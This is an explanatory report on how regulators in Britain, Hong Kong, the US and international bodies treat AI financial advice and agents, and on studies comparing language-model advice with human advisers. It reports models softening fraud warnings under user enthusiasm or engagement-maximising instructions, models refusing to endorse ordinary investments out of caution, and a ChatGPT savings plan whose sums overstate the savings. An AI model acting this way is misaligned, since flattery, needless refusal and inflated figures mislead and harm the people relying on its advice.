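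Hong Kong was stricter about human review. In a circular to licensed firms in November 2024, its Securities and Futures Commission classed investment recommendations, advice and research from a language model as high-risk uses. For these, it expected firms to validate the model, test whether rewording a question changes the answer, and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before a client receives it. Applied strictly, the human check rules out a chatbot that advises clients on investments by itself, whereas the FCA allows fully automated advice if the firm can meet its duties. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, also opened a sandbox for generative AI in 2024, where banks can test systems with technical help and feedback from supervisors.

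The international documents are less strict. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets worldwide, published a toolkit for supervisors on May 25, 2026. It covers the full life of an AI system, from traditional machine learning to agents, but is neither binding nor prescriptive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). It also deals with dependence on a few AI suppliers, which supervisors could easily miss if they look at one firm at a time. The toolkit complements national rules and does not replace them, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). IOSCO will next review how firms govern, disclose and keep records of their AI, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory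 Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, wrote for financial institutions instead. In 2026 it sought comments on a set of "sound practices" for adopting AI and planned a final report for the G20 later that year, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026). Neither body approves systems or sets an accuracy standard that firms must meet, so the evidence a firm must produce depends on its national regulator.

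| | Before launch | After launch | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA practice findings | Test outcomes for different kinds of customer, and stress-test the system | Monitor live outcomes, with clear triggers for people to step in | Get notice from the supplier and keep a fallback |
| MAS draft guidelines | Validate the system | Watch for drift, and be able to switch the system off | Decide whether the change is significant and, if so, validate again |

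Both regulators leave the firm to judge how much testing is enough, which can be difficult when the model changes. The firm needs to keep the result for each question as well as the overall score, because a model with a higher score can still make new errors. Suppose the old model answers 950 of 1,000 test questions about pensions correctly and the new one answers 960. The new model may have fixed 35 of the old errors and introduced 25 new ones. If most of the 25 concern guaranteed incomes, the firm should keep the old model for questions on that topic or stop the chatbot from answering them.

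### How much firms let AI agents do

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in British finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on October 26. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI. Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey were asked about agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports their answers. A firm could appear in more than one row of the table.

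| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% therefore represents about two firms, so one more or one fewer would change it by half. It probably understates how often people only observe, because some of the 46% whose agents follow preset rules may already be at Mills's observer level. The figure also does not cover all automated lending, since a conventional scorecard that refuses a loan is not an AI agent.

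Most of the agents helped with office work and coding. Only 16% of the firms used agents for automated communication with customers, rising to 34% when firms that planned to do so in the next year are included. No more than 9% used or planned to use them for any one of the most sensitive tasks, such as making payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

Checks weaken after launch. Among the same firms, 94% had company-wide policies or standards for AI, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews. For systems they had built themselves, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those that firms rated highly material,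 so firms understand many of their most important systems less well than the ones they built themselves.

The survey has clear limits. The regulators invited all firms to take part in July (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), so firms chose whether to respond, and those with an AI programme to describe may have been keener to do so. The ten most active respondents accounted for 43% of the reported systems. The 2024 survey found that 75% of firms used AI, but the regulators warn against direct comparison because the respondents and the questions have changed. The percentages also give a large bank and a small broker equal weight, however many customers their agents deal with.

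### Reporting failures and near-misses

One firm's monitoring helps other firms only if somebody collects the results. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Rusu said in her October speech that the FCA's existing rules on reporting major incidents will also cover significant AI failures and near-misses. She called near-miss reporting for AI agents "a regulatory priority".

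Regulators can use near-misses to estimate what would happen if a firm removed its reviewers. For example, a pension firm's system might prepare 40,000 transfers a year for staff to approve. Staff block 30 transfers that would have given up a valuable guarantee, and miss two. If the firm reports only actual harm, the FCA learns of two cases. Including near-misses raises the total to 32, which is roughly how many customers would have lost a guarantee if the system had acted alone. That estimate bears directly on whether the firm should move its staff from approver to observer.

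Much depends on what counts as significant. An outage is easy to notice because customers can't log in, and the firm knows when it started. A chatbot can give 500 people slightly unsuitable advice while running perfectly, and no single case may look serious enough to report. The firm may see the pattern only if it samples old conversations and has someone grade them.

Counting near-misses can also make careless firms look safer than they are. If a second pension firm has the same system but its reviewers approve everything, it will block no transfers and report no near-misses, even though all 32 of its customers lose their guarantees. The FCA would need to know how many cases each firm checked and how many planted errors its reviewers caught before treating a low count as a good sign.

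## What happens when the adviser is a chatbot that no regulator has authorised?

The duties described so far apply to firms that a regulator has authorised or registered. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT can advise someone on their savings even though its maker has never applied for permission to do so. Whether the maker is breaking the law depends on what the assistant tells the user, how the company makes money and which country the user lives in.

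### One conversation, several legal lines

Suppose Hannah, who has $40,000 to invest and owes $15,000 on credit cards, asks a chatbot instead of a robo-adviser. She starts by asking what an index fund is. A few questions later she mentions the debt, and the chatbot tells her to pay it off first, which her robo-adviser never did. It then tells her how to invest the remaining $25,000. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, describes the same progression, in which the chatbot explains a product, sets out the options and, when pressed, says what it would do in the user's position.

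The table shows where each country's law might treat the answers as regulated, assuming Hannah lived there and had the same sums in the local currency.

| What the chatbot does | UK financial services law | US investment adviser law |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what an index fund is | Outside | Outside |
| Compares the risks of shares and bonds in general | Outside, as guidance | Probably outside, as impersonal information |
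| Tells her to pay off her card debt first | Possibly debt counselling | Outside, because a card debt is not a security |
| Tells her to put 80% of the rest in shares and 20% in bonds | Probably outside, because it names no particular investment | Possibly investment advice |
| Tells her to buy a named fund | Possibly investment advice | Possibly investment advice |
| Places the order for her | Possibly arranging a deal too | Possibly acting as a broker too |

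British law regulates advice on more kinds of product than the American law on investment advisers does, including some debts and mortgages. The American law covers only advice on securities, such as shares, bonds and funds, but it can apply to a recommended mix of them even if the adviser names no fund. A chatbot designed to fall outside the law in one country could therefore be covered in the other.

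### "By way of business"

The UK's "personal recommendation" test applies only to authorised firms. For everyone else, the law keeps an older, wider definition of investment advice. It covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the adviser ignores the customer's circumstances. A chatbot that names a fund for Hannah looks very much like an adviser under that definition.

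But a company needs authorisation only if it carries on the activity "by way of business". The FCA's perimeter guidance treats this as a matter of judgment. The factors include how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, how large it is, and what share of the company's activities it makes up. None is likely to be decisive alone. The test for investment advice is narrower, because the advice has to amount to a business in its own right.

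A man who recommends a fund to his brother-in-law clearly fails this test, and an advice firm clearly meets it. A chatbot's maker is harder to classify. Its service runs continuously and it sells subscriptions, which suggests a business, but most of its users' questions may be about recipes, homework and code. Investments could make up a tiny share of its activity even if it gives investment advice to more people than any advice firm does.

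Hassans calls this an open question, because the developer has not set out to give financial advice and the user has not engaged anyone to provide it.

### Why regulated firms complain

Since April 2026, authorised British firms have been able to offer targeted support, which falls between guidance and full advice and which Lewis Silkin (2026) describes as "group-based" guidance. For example, a bank might define a group of customers aged 30 to 50 who hold over £20,000 in cash and have no expensive debts, and suggest that they consider a particular diversified fund.

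Targeted support lets the bank say more than it could before, but still less than a chatbot does. Hannah would not belong to that group because of her card debt. To draw up a plan based on her debts, job and the date she hopes to retire, the bank would have to give her full advice, check that the advice was suitable, keep records and answer for mistakes. A chatbot can draw up the same plan in seconds without any of those duties. Mills notes that a general-purpose tool may draw on an individual's prompts and data, whereas targeted support works from what a group has in common.

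Banks have asked the FCA to scrutinise chatbots that give financial advice, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). The banks have a commercial interest in restricting competitors, but their request has some merit. Mills warns of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company gains an advantage by offering much the same service outside the rules. Aveni, a company that sells AI to financial firms, reports that a Treasury plan published in July also recommended a review of advice-like output from general-purpose models, including its effect on the "level playing field".

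How chatbots earn money may matter more than who has to keep records. Mills mentions referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing, in which the assistant steers users towards certain providers. If a fund manager paid to have its fund suggested, Hannah would face the same sort of conflict of interest that Schwab's clients faced with their cash, and the chatbot company would have no adviser's duty to put her interests first.

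### The American test

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as someone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. SEC staff have long read "compensation" to include any economic benefit, even if the adviser doesn't charge separately for the advice, so a monthly subscription to a chatbot could count.

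The Act excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had run an advisory business until the SEC revoked his registration, after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

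Lowe won. The Court held that the exclusion covered his newsletters because they offered disinterested commentary to the general public and did not tailor advice to any subscriber's needs. It contrasted them with the personal relationship between an adviser and a client. Three justices would have ruled for Lowe on free speech grounds instead, but they also distinguished publishing from personally handling a client's affairs.

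A chatbot resembles both a newsletter and a personal adviser. Anyone can subscribe to it, and its explanation of index funds is much the same for everybody. But it writes each answer for one reader, and when it tells Hannah to put $20,000 of her remaining money into shares because she is 41 and has a secure job, that advice is personal. Its maker's claim to be a publisher weakens as the chatbot bases its answers on more information about the user.

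The SEC's Brian Daly left the questions about registration open in February 2026. The wording of the Act leaves it unclear, for example, whether a company is "in the business" of advising on securities if millions of people ask its chatbot about shares but those conversations are a small part of what it sells. If the company had to register, it would also need to know when its fiduciary duty began. A duty that applied to every conversation mentioning a share price would be very broad, but one that began only when a user asked for a recommendation would depend on how the user phrased the question.

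### ChatGPT with a link to the bank

OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a product that tests these definitions. On May 15 the company began letting American Pro subscribers link their financial accounts to ChatGPT, and by June 25 it had extended this to the cheaper Plus plan. Users can link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. ChatGPT can then read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts. It shows her a dashboard of her spending, upcoming payments and portfolio performance, and can remember facts she mentions, such as a loan from her parents. It can't see full account numbers or change the accounts.

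The announcement compares two answers to a request for help with saving a little more. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gives general tips, such as cancelling unused subscriptions. When accounts are linked, it reviews three months of the user's spending, sets monthly limits of $450 for dining and $300 for shopping, and estimates total savings of about $705 a month. It then recommends an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings.

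The sums in this answer are wrong. The user had spent about $1,620 on dining between February 1 and May 9, or roughly $500 a month, so a $450 limit would save about $50 a month, not the $200 in the plan. The same check on the other categories reduces the total saving to around $300, and anyone who set up the $500 transfer could run short each month. The Advisers Act would not cover this advice, because a restaurant budget does not involve securities.

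Other uses come closer to regulated advice. OpenAI reports that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and financial plans. If one of them links a brokerage account and asks whether to sell a fund, the answer will concern a security, draw on her holdings and come from a service she pays for. OpenAI could still argue that it is not in the business of advising on securities, but that argument is harder to make for a finance product with its own page and dashboard than for a chatbot that happens to answer a question about shares.

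In its announcement, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "is not a replacement for professional financial advice" but doesn't mention registration as an investment adviser. A disclaimer may lead some users to check an answer elsewhere, but it doesn't determine the company's legal status, which depends on what the service does. European regulators similarly hold robo-advisers responsible for the suitability of their advice, even when they publish a disclaimer.

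OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to help people act on its answers. In one planned use, a customer would get a credit card recommendation, see her chances of approval and apply without leaving the chat. Intuit, a financial software company, would supply the service. In Britain, introducing a customer to a lender can count as credit broking, which needs authorisation. Reading her bank accounts on her behalf is also a regulated payment service. OpenAI or a partner could therefore need permission to offer the product in Britain, regardless of whether the chatbot gave advice.

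### The perimeter review

Mills's first recommendation was that the FCA review general-purpose language models outside the regulatory perimeter. The review would cover how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm might result, and how the models affect competition. Lawyers would examine how the boundary between advice and guidance works in a conversation and how the business test applies to a general-purpose tool. The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

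Mills did not propose extending the perimeter now. He suggested that the FCA monitor how far people rely on AI, talk to the companies, and prepare measures it could tighten if it found harm. One such measure is the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can subject a specific activity to FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. In the longer term, he wants the FCA to ask for more direct powers under that regime and under consumer law.

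He wanted the review finished within three to six months of his report, published on July 6, so the later deadline is January 6, 2027. The FCA has said it is building the recommendation into its current work, but as of early December it does not appear to have announced a separate review or any findings.

The FCA's public statements suggest caution. Hughes (2026), in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT*, reported in September that members of the House of Lords had challenged the regulator over whether to bring platforms such as ChatGPT within the regulatory perimeter. On October 13 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the perimeter might eventually have to shift for AI and advice, but he said this was a question for society and Parliament and did not ask for new powers.

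Six days later, Jessica Rusu said that the FCA's answer was to "make the existing boundary clearer" rather than simply to expand its remit, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. The FCA also asked AI providers for clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers, The Paypers reports. Among people who use AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believe they are protected. A clearer boundary would help them learn that they are not, but it would not give them protection.

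### Agents that borrow, pay and invest

The FCA was firmer about AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which it published on November 24, 2026 for technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms. According to The Paypers, the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A business that calls itself a technology provider is not exempt, and may need authorisation for activities including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice.

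A product can also come to need authorisation after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that need authorisation. The company would have to repeat its legal assessment whenever it added such a function. If an update gave Hannah's chatbot a "buy" button, its maker might need permission that it had not needed before.

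Customers may also send agents to deal with banks and other authorised firms. The FCA expects a firm to work out how it will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The firm should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and who would be liable if one went wrong. Suppose Hannah lets an agent spend up to £500 a month on bills and it pays a fraudulent invoice for £480. The payment is within her limit, so the bank could reasonably believe she had authorised it, but she would say she never agreed to pay a fraudster.

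The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate, including approving each transaction (the approver level of Mills's scale) and letting the agent work within preset limits (the observer level). Approving every payment would give Hannah a chance to notice the false invoice, but if she approves 40 genuine bills a month, she may not read the next one closely.

The FCA can punish companies that break the existing rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines, public censure, bans on individuals and prosecution. The FCA also invites companies to talk to it before launch and plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with technology providers, financial firms and policymakers.

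Meta launched a more limited version of its Muse agent in Britain in the same week. It can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online but, unlike the American version, cannot read bank balances, investments or mortgage details to give personalised financial guidance. Meta told reporters that it wanted to connect Muse to British banks, but only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

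### Should the perimeter move?

The main argument for requiring chatbots to be authorised is that customers could get redress. If an authorised British firm puts a customer into an unsuitable fund and she loses £6,000, she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman can order the firm to compensate her. If an unauthorised chatbot recommends the same fund, she would probably have to sue a foreign company whose terms of use describe the chatbot's answers as information rather than advice. Authorisation would also let the FCA check whether recommendations were paid for and make a company correct an error that affected thousands of people.

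The main objection is that companies would rather have their chatbots refuse questions than accept the duties. Hassans argues that bringing every general-purpose model inside the regulatory perimeter would be unworkable and would probably lead companies to make the tools refuse all questions about money. People who could never pay for advice would lose the most. Muse gives this objection some support, since British users cannot for now use a service that is available to Americans. But Meta withheld only the personalised help that depends on account data, and it may add that help once it has the licences.

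How the two sides balance depends on how good the answers are and how much a company earns from each user. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their savings, and 950 gain £200 each while 50 lose £2,000 each, the gains total £190,000 and the losses £100,000. If the chatbot refused to answer, the group would be £90,000 worse off, though the 50 would avoid their losses. Compensating those 50 would cost the company £100 for each of the 1,000 users. A company that earns £240 a year from each subscriber might accept that cost and keep answering. One that earns £15 a year from each free user would almost certainly stop, so people without subscriptions would lose help first.

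This favours narrower rules over full authorisation for everything a chatbot says about money. The Treasury and the FCA could, for example, use the Designated Activities Regime to ban undisclosed payments for recommendations, or to require a complaints process for products that link to bank accounts, while leaving general explanations alone. Such rules would cost companies less, but would leave Hannah without compensation for most bad advice. They would probably not cover a model that she downloads and runs on her own computer, because no company would be providing the service.

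## How reliable is AI financial advice, and compared with whom?

In several tests published in 2026, language models gave mostly sound general financial advice and recognised obvious frauds. But they relied heavily on clients' stated willingness to take risks, and a small change in that answer could shift a large part of a client's savings. Human advisers also have serious faults, some of which the models don't share. Nobody appears to have compared the two on real clients making real decisions, so it is unclear which is more reliable overall.

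### How good is the advice?

The most realistic questions came from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), which asked 1,000 ordinary American adults to describe their finances to a language model, then ask it how much to spend and how to invest. The researchers used these messages to simulate what would happen to people who followed the advice all their lives. Each simulated person started work at 22 with no savings. Every year the researchers took a message from a real person of similar age, income and employment, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A second model turned the answer into dollar amounts. The simulation then drew that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random.

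Following the advice would have improved on what most people do. A third of the respondents owned no shares, but nearly everyone in the simulation owned some, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced the proportion of their money in shares from about the age of 45. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, whereas almost all the simulated people had more than that by 30.

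GPT-5.2's advice was weaker in its details. When a simulated person lost her job, her income fell by about half and GPT-5.2 told her to cut her spending by a similar proportion, even if she had enough savings to avoid it. It seldom told people to rebalance their portfolios. In retirement, over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of savings or less, which matches a popular rule of thumb but is much more cautious than the economic theory the researchers used as a benchmark. Overall, it recommended so much saving that the advice would suit only someone who valued a dollar of spending next year more than a dollar today. A more detailed message written by the researchers fixed some of these faults, so part of the problem was what people left out of their questions.

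Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models use all the information a client gives them. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, number of dependents, risk tolerance and other characteristics, and asked four OpenAI models to build each client a portfolio from 20 products. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the portfolios from these characteristics and measured how much each one contributed to the prediction.

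The client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight in how much of the portfolio GPT-4o, an older model, put in equities, and between 54% and 69% with three versions of GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo measure this concentration by squaring each characteristic's share of the weight and adding the squares. Ten equally weighted characteristics would score 0.1, and a single characteristic with all the weight would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for equities, nearly all of it from risk tolerance (0.88² ≈ 0.77). Making the models search the web first spread the portfolios over more products, but it also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client.

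Ross and Lo conclude that current models are probably not suitable advisers, because they rely on a client's stated willingness to risk losses, while suitability also depends on her capacity to bear them. But their test doesn't show how many of the portfolios were unsuitable, and the clients were somewhat artificial, since the researchers varied age, income and savings independently. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and found them generally capable of suitable advice. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues saw the same reliance on stated risk tolerance but considered it broadly appropriate.

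### The same client on another day

An answer with this much influence needs to be dependable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. They had four possible answers, and 41% gave a different one the second time. The researchers described 800 of the households to seven models from five companies, once with each answer and everything else unchanged.

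The recommended proportion of shares changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for the households whose answer had changed. For Hannah, who has $40,000 to invest, 24 to 35 points is $9,600 to $14,000. When the researchers sent the same message twice, the recommended proportion changed by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A test that repeats the same question, like Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, would therefore have missed most of the problem.

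Some movement is right, because people's attitudes do change and advice should follow them. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula from the theory of psychological testing:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers (0.47), and R² is the share of the variation in answers that characteristics such as age and income can predict (0.21). This gives λ = 0.33, so when someone's answer moves by one level, the best estimate of their true attitude moves by a third of a level. By this standard, the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. That factor depends on several assumptions, including that the 2008 financial crisis did not change many people's real attitudes between the two interviews. If the answers were much more reliable than they seem, with ρ at 0.8, the factor would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5. The swings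 do not depend on the formula, and they were about as large in a second set of people who answered twice within six months, with no crisis in between.

Advice was least stable for younger clients, with an average swing of 20 points for households under 40 compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over. This was partly because younger people changed their answers more often and partly because the models capped older clients' shares at a lower level.

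Warning models that people's answers are unreliable reduced the swings for most of them, but it also raised the recommended proportion of shares from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk at all. Having the model ask the client about an answer that differed from her previous one worked much better. In a scripted test, when the client replied that she had picked the wrong statement, the advice moved by 1.9 points on average, compared with 33.5 when the model didn't ask. When she said she had really changed her mind, the models still adjusted the portfolio. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted one.

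Bakshi and colleagues do not argue that the models are worse than people. Any adviser who bases a portfolio largely on one answer has this problem, including a robo-adviser with a five-question form.

AI advice can also differ between two people who send the same message. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not mention the writer's sex, and GPT-5.2 recommended putting more into diversified share funds when the message said the writer was a man. This effect accounted for about a third of the difference between the advice men and women received, and the rest came from what they wrote. In the simulation, people who followed advice based on men's messages had about 5% more wealth at 60 than those who followed advice based on women's messages.

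### Frauds and other worst cases

Language models tend to agree with their users, so they could encourage a user who is excited about a fraud to invest in it. Powdthavee (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, using seven models and 12 invented investments. Six were plainly fraudulent or impossible, such as a fund that promised 40% a year with no volatility. In half of the 3,360 conversations the user was enthusiastic from the start, and in later messages the user pressed the model to agree.

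None of the models endorsed a fraud in its first answer. When 1,201 American adults played the adviser in the same scenarios, 13% to 14% of those who saw a fraud endorsed it. The models also resisted pressure better, and switched to endorsing an investment in only 9 of 3,350 later answers. But GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a five-point scale after one enthusiastic reply, whereas Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger.

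An adviser who endorsed nothing would also get a perfect score on frauds. The models endorsed the safe, legitimate investments, such as an index fund, in 44% of cases, compared with 78% for the human participants. They almost never endorsed the riskier legitimate ones. Such caution may be sensible when a model knows little about the client, but constant caution can harm her by keeping her out of ordinary investments or teaching her to ignore warnings. Powdthavee also found that instructing a model to maximise user satisfaction weakened its fraud warnings but did not eliminate them. A company that earns money from engagement could therefore make its adviser less safe by changing only the model's instructions.

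The participants were lay people, so the result does not show that models beat licensed advisers. The frauds were also more obvious than real ones often are. None of these four studies tested the case of a client giving up a guaranteed pension, which worries British regulators most.

| Study | Models | Cases | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with checks on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra | Messages from 1,000 US adults | What respondents do now, and economic theory |
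| Ross and Lo | GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano | 1,000 invented clients | No one |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Claude 5.5 models (Haiku and Sonnet) | 800 real households | The same household with another answer |
| Powdthavee | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 3 | 12 invented investments | 1,201 lay people |

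Powdthavee tested the oldest models, and newer ones may well resist pressure better. The reliance on risk tolerance has lasted longer. It was weaker in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o, but Bakshi and colleagues still found large swings in models from the autumn of 2026. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) covers a generation in between, with GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choosing portfolios for the same 1,000 hypothetical investors. None of these studies includes the most capable models available in December 2026.

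### What human advisers get wrong

The human baseline is the error rate of the people whose work a system would replace. For British advisers, the best figure comes from the FCA's *Assessing Suitability Review* (2017), which examined 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice that 656 firms gave in 2015. The FCA chose the firms at random within size groups so that the results would represent the whole sector. It judged 93.1% of the advice suitable and 4.3% unsuitable. The remaining 2.5% was unclear because the file held too little information, which itself breaks the rules. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate of suitable advice was probably between 91.2% and 94.7%.

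The unsuitable cases often involved a portfolio that did not match the client's willingness or ability to take risks, or a recommendation to give up a valuable guarantee without good reason. Advisers did much worse at explaining their services and charges, with 41.7% of the files breaking the disclosure rules. The FCA planned to repeat the review in 2019 but does not appear to have published a comparable figure since, so the 93.1% figure is based on advice that is now 11 years old.

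The 93% overall rate of suitable advice is an average over mostly simple cases, and the rate can be much lower for harder ones. In a 2019 speech, Debbie Gupta, then the FCA's head of supervision for financial advice, said that only around 50% of advice on transfers out of defined benefit pensions was suitable. These pensions pay a guaranteed income for life, and the average transfer was worth £352,000, so transferring is one of the largest decisions a client makes. Some clients had a single 30-minute meeting before the transfer went ahead. Gupta (2019) did not say how the FCA had chosen the files, so the 50% may not represent every firm, and the FCA was already consulting on tighter rules.

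Suitability reviews look at one file at a time, so they can miss advisers who give every client similar advice. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) examined the accounts of about 800,000 clients of more than 10,000 Canadian advisers. Clients' recorded characteristics, including age, income and risk tolerance, explained only 13% of the variation in the share of their portfolios held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th changed a client's risky share by 20 percentage points, more than the average swing in the tests by Bakshi and colleagues.

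Researchers followed clients who changed advisers and found that the adviser affected the client's portfolio, even after allowing for cautious clients choosing cautious advisers. The best predictor of a client's portfolio was the adviser's own portfolio. Clients paid nearly 2.7% of their assets a year in fees, about 1.7 percentage points more than they would have paid in a fund that automatically adjusts its mix of investments with the client's age. Advisers persuaded clients to hold more shares, which added an estimated 1.8 percentage points a year to expected returns, but the extra fees took nearly all of that gain.

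Some bad advice comes from conflicts of interest. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with either sensible or flawed portfolios to American advisers. The advisers often encouraged clients who were chasing recent high returns, and pushed funds with higher fees even when a client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

Other advisers give bad advice because they believe it is good. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) cites research, including work by Linnainmaa and colleagues, showing that advisers steer clients towards the same underperforming funds they hold themselves. Banning commissions would not help much here, since an adviser who invests her own savings in an expensive fund has no reason to think she is misleading anyone.

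The Canadian and American studies are old, and rules on fees and commissions have changed in many countries. Newer work suggests that advisers still project their own preferences onto clients. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which professionals responded more than lay people to the investor's characteristics, but also to their own income and aversion to risk. A later study led by Rumpf, cited by Bakshi and colleagues, found that a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice. Models therefore seem to rely too much on the client's stated risk tolerance, whereas human advisers seem to be influenced too much by their own circumstances and preferences.

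### The closest comparison so far

In the published version of Baeckström and Matkovskyy's study, which King's College London summarises in *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose one of seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients.

Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did and distinguished less between clients. With the most cautious model's portfolio, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300, almost the same as the model's. But some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' choices.

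These sums measure how much risk an adviser recommends more than how good the advice is. The researchers assumed that riskier portfolios earn more, so an adviser who recommends more risk automatically gets a larger sum. A client who can't afford a loss may be better off with the advice that produces a smaller one. The human advisers were private bankers with very wealthy clients, and they answered in late 2019 and early 2020, several years before the AI models existed. Ordinary savers would probably see a different kind of adviser or have no adviser at all.

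### Why the figures don't line up

The FCA's 93.1% is not directly comparable with a model's test score because the two measure different work. A model in an experiment usually gets a complete and accurate profile, whereas a human adviser has to find out the facts. Gupta described a file that recorded a client's health as good, although the client had a hereditary heart condition that was one of his main reasons for wanting to transfer. A model given that profile would have had the wrong facts too. Models can also interview clients, but few tests have measured how well they do it. One of these, *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), which Ross and Lo mention, found that models drew out people's preferences about as well as a human but gave poor advice when they got the preferences wrong.

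The same difference affects the figures on personalisation. In Ross and Lo's study, client characteristics explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's equity recommendations, compared with 13% in the Canadian portfolios. Some of that gap is real, but part of it arises because only the client's profile varied in the experiment, whereas Canadian clients could reject advice, keep old investments or tell their advisers things that no database recorded.

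Differences in the mix of cases can also reverse a comparison. Suppose human advisers get 95% of simple cases right and 50% of complex ones, and 10% of their cases are complex. Their overall score is 90.5%. An AI that scores 93% on a test of only simple cases looks better, even though it does worse than the advisers on simple cases and was not tested on complex ones.

Other studies measure financial outcomes, which depend on fees as well as the choice of portfolio. An adviser can recommend a suitable portfolio and charge too much for it, and a reviewer who looks only at the mix of shares and bonds would not notice. If investments return 5% a year before fees, $100,000 grows over 20 years to about $219,000 with a 1% annual fee and $158,000 with the 2.7% that the Canadian clients paid.

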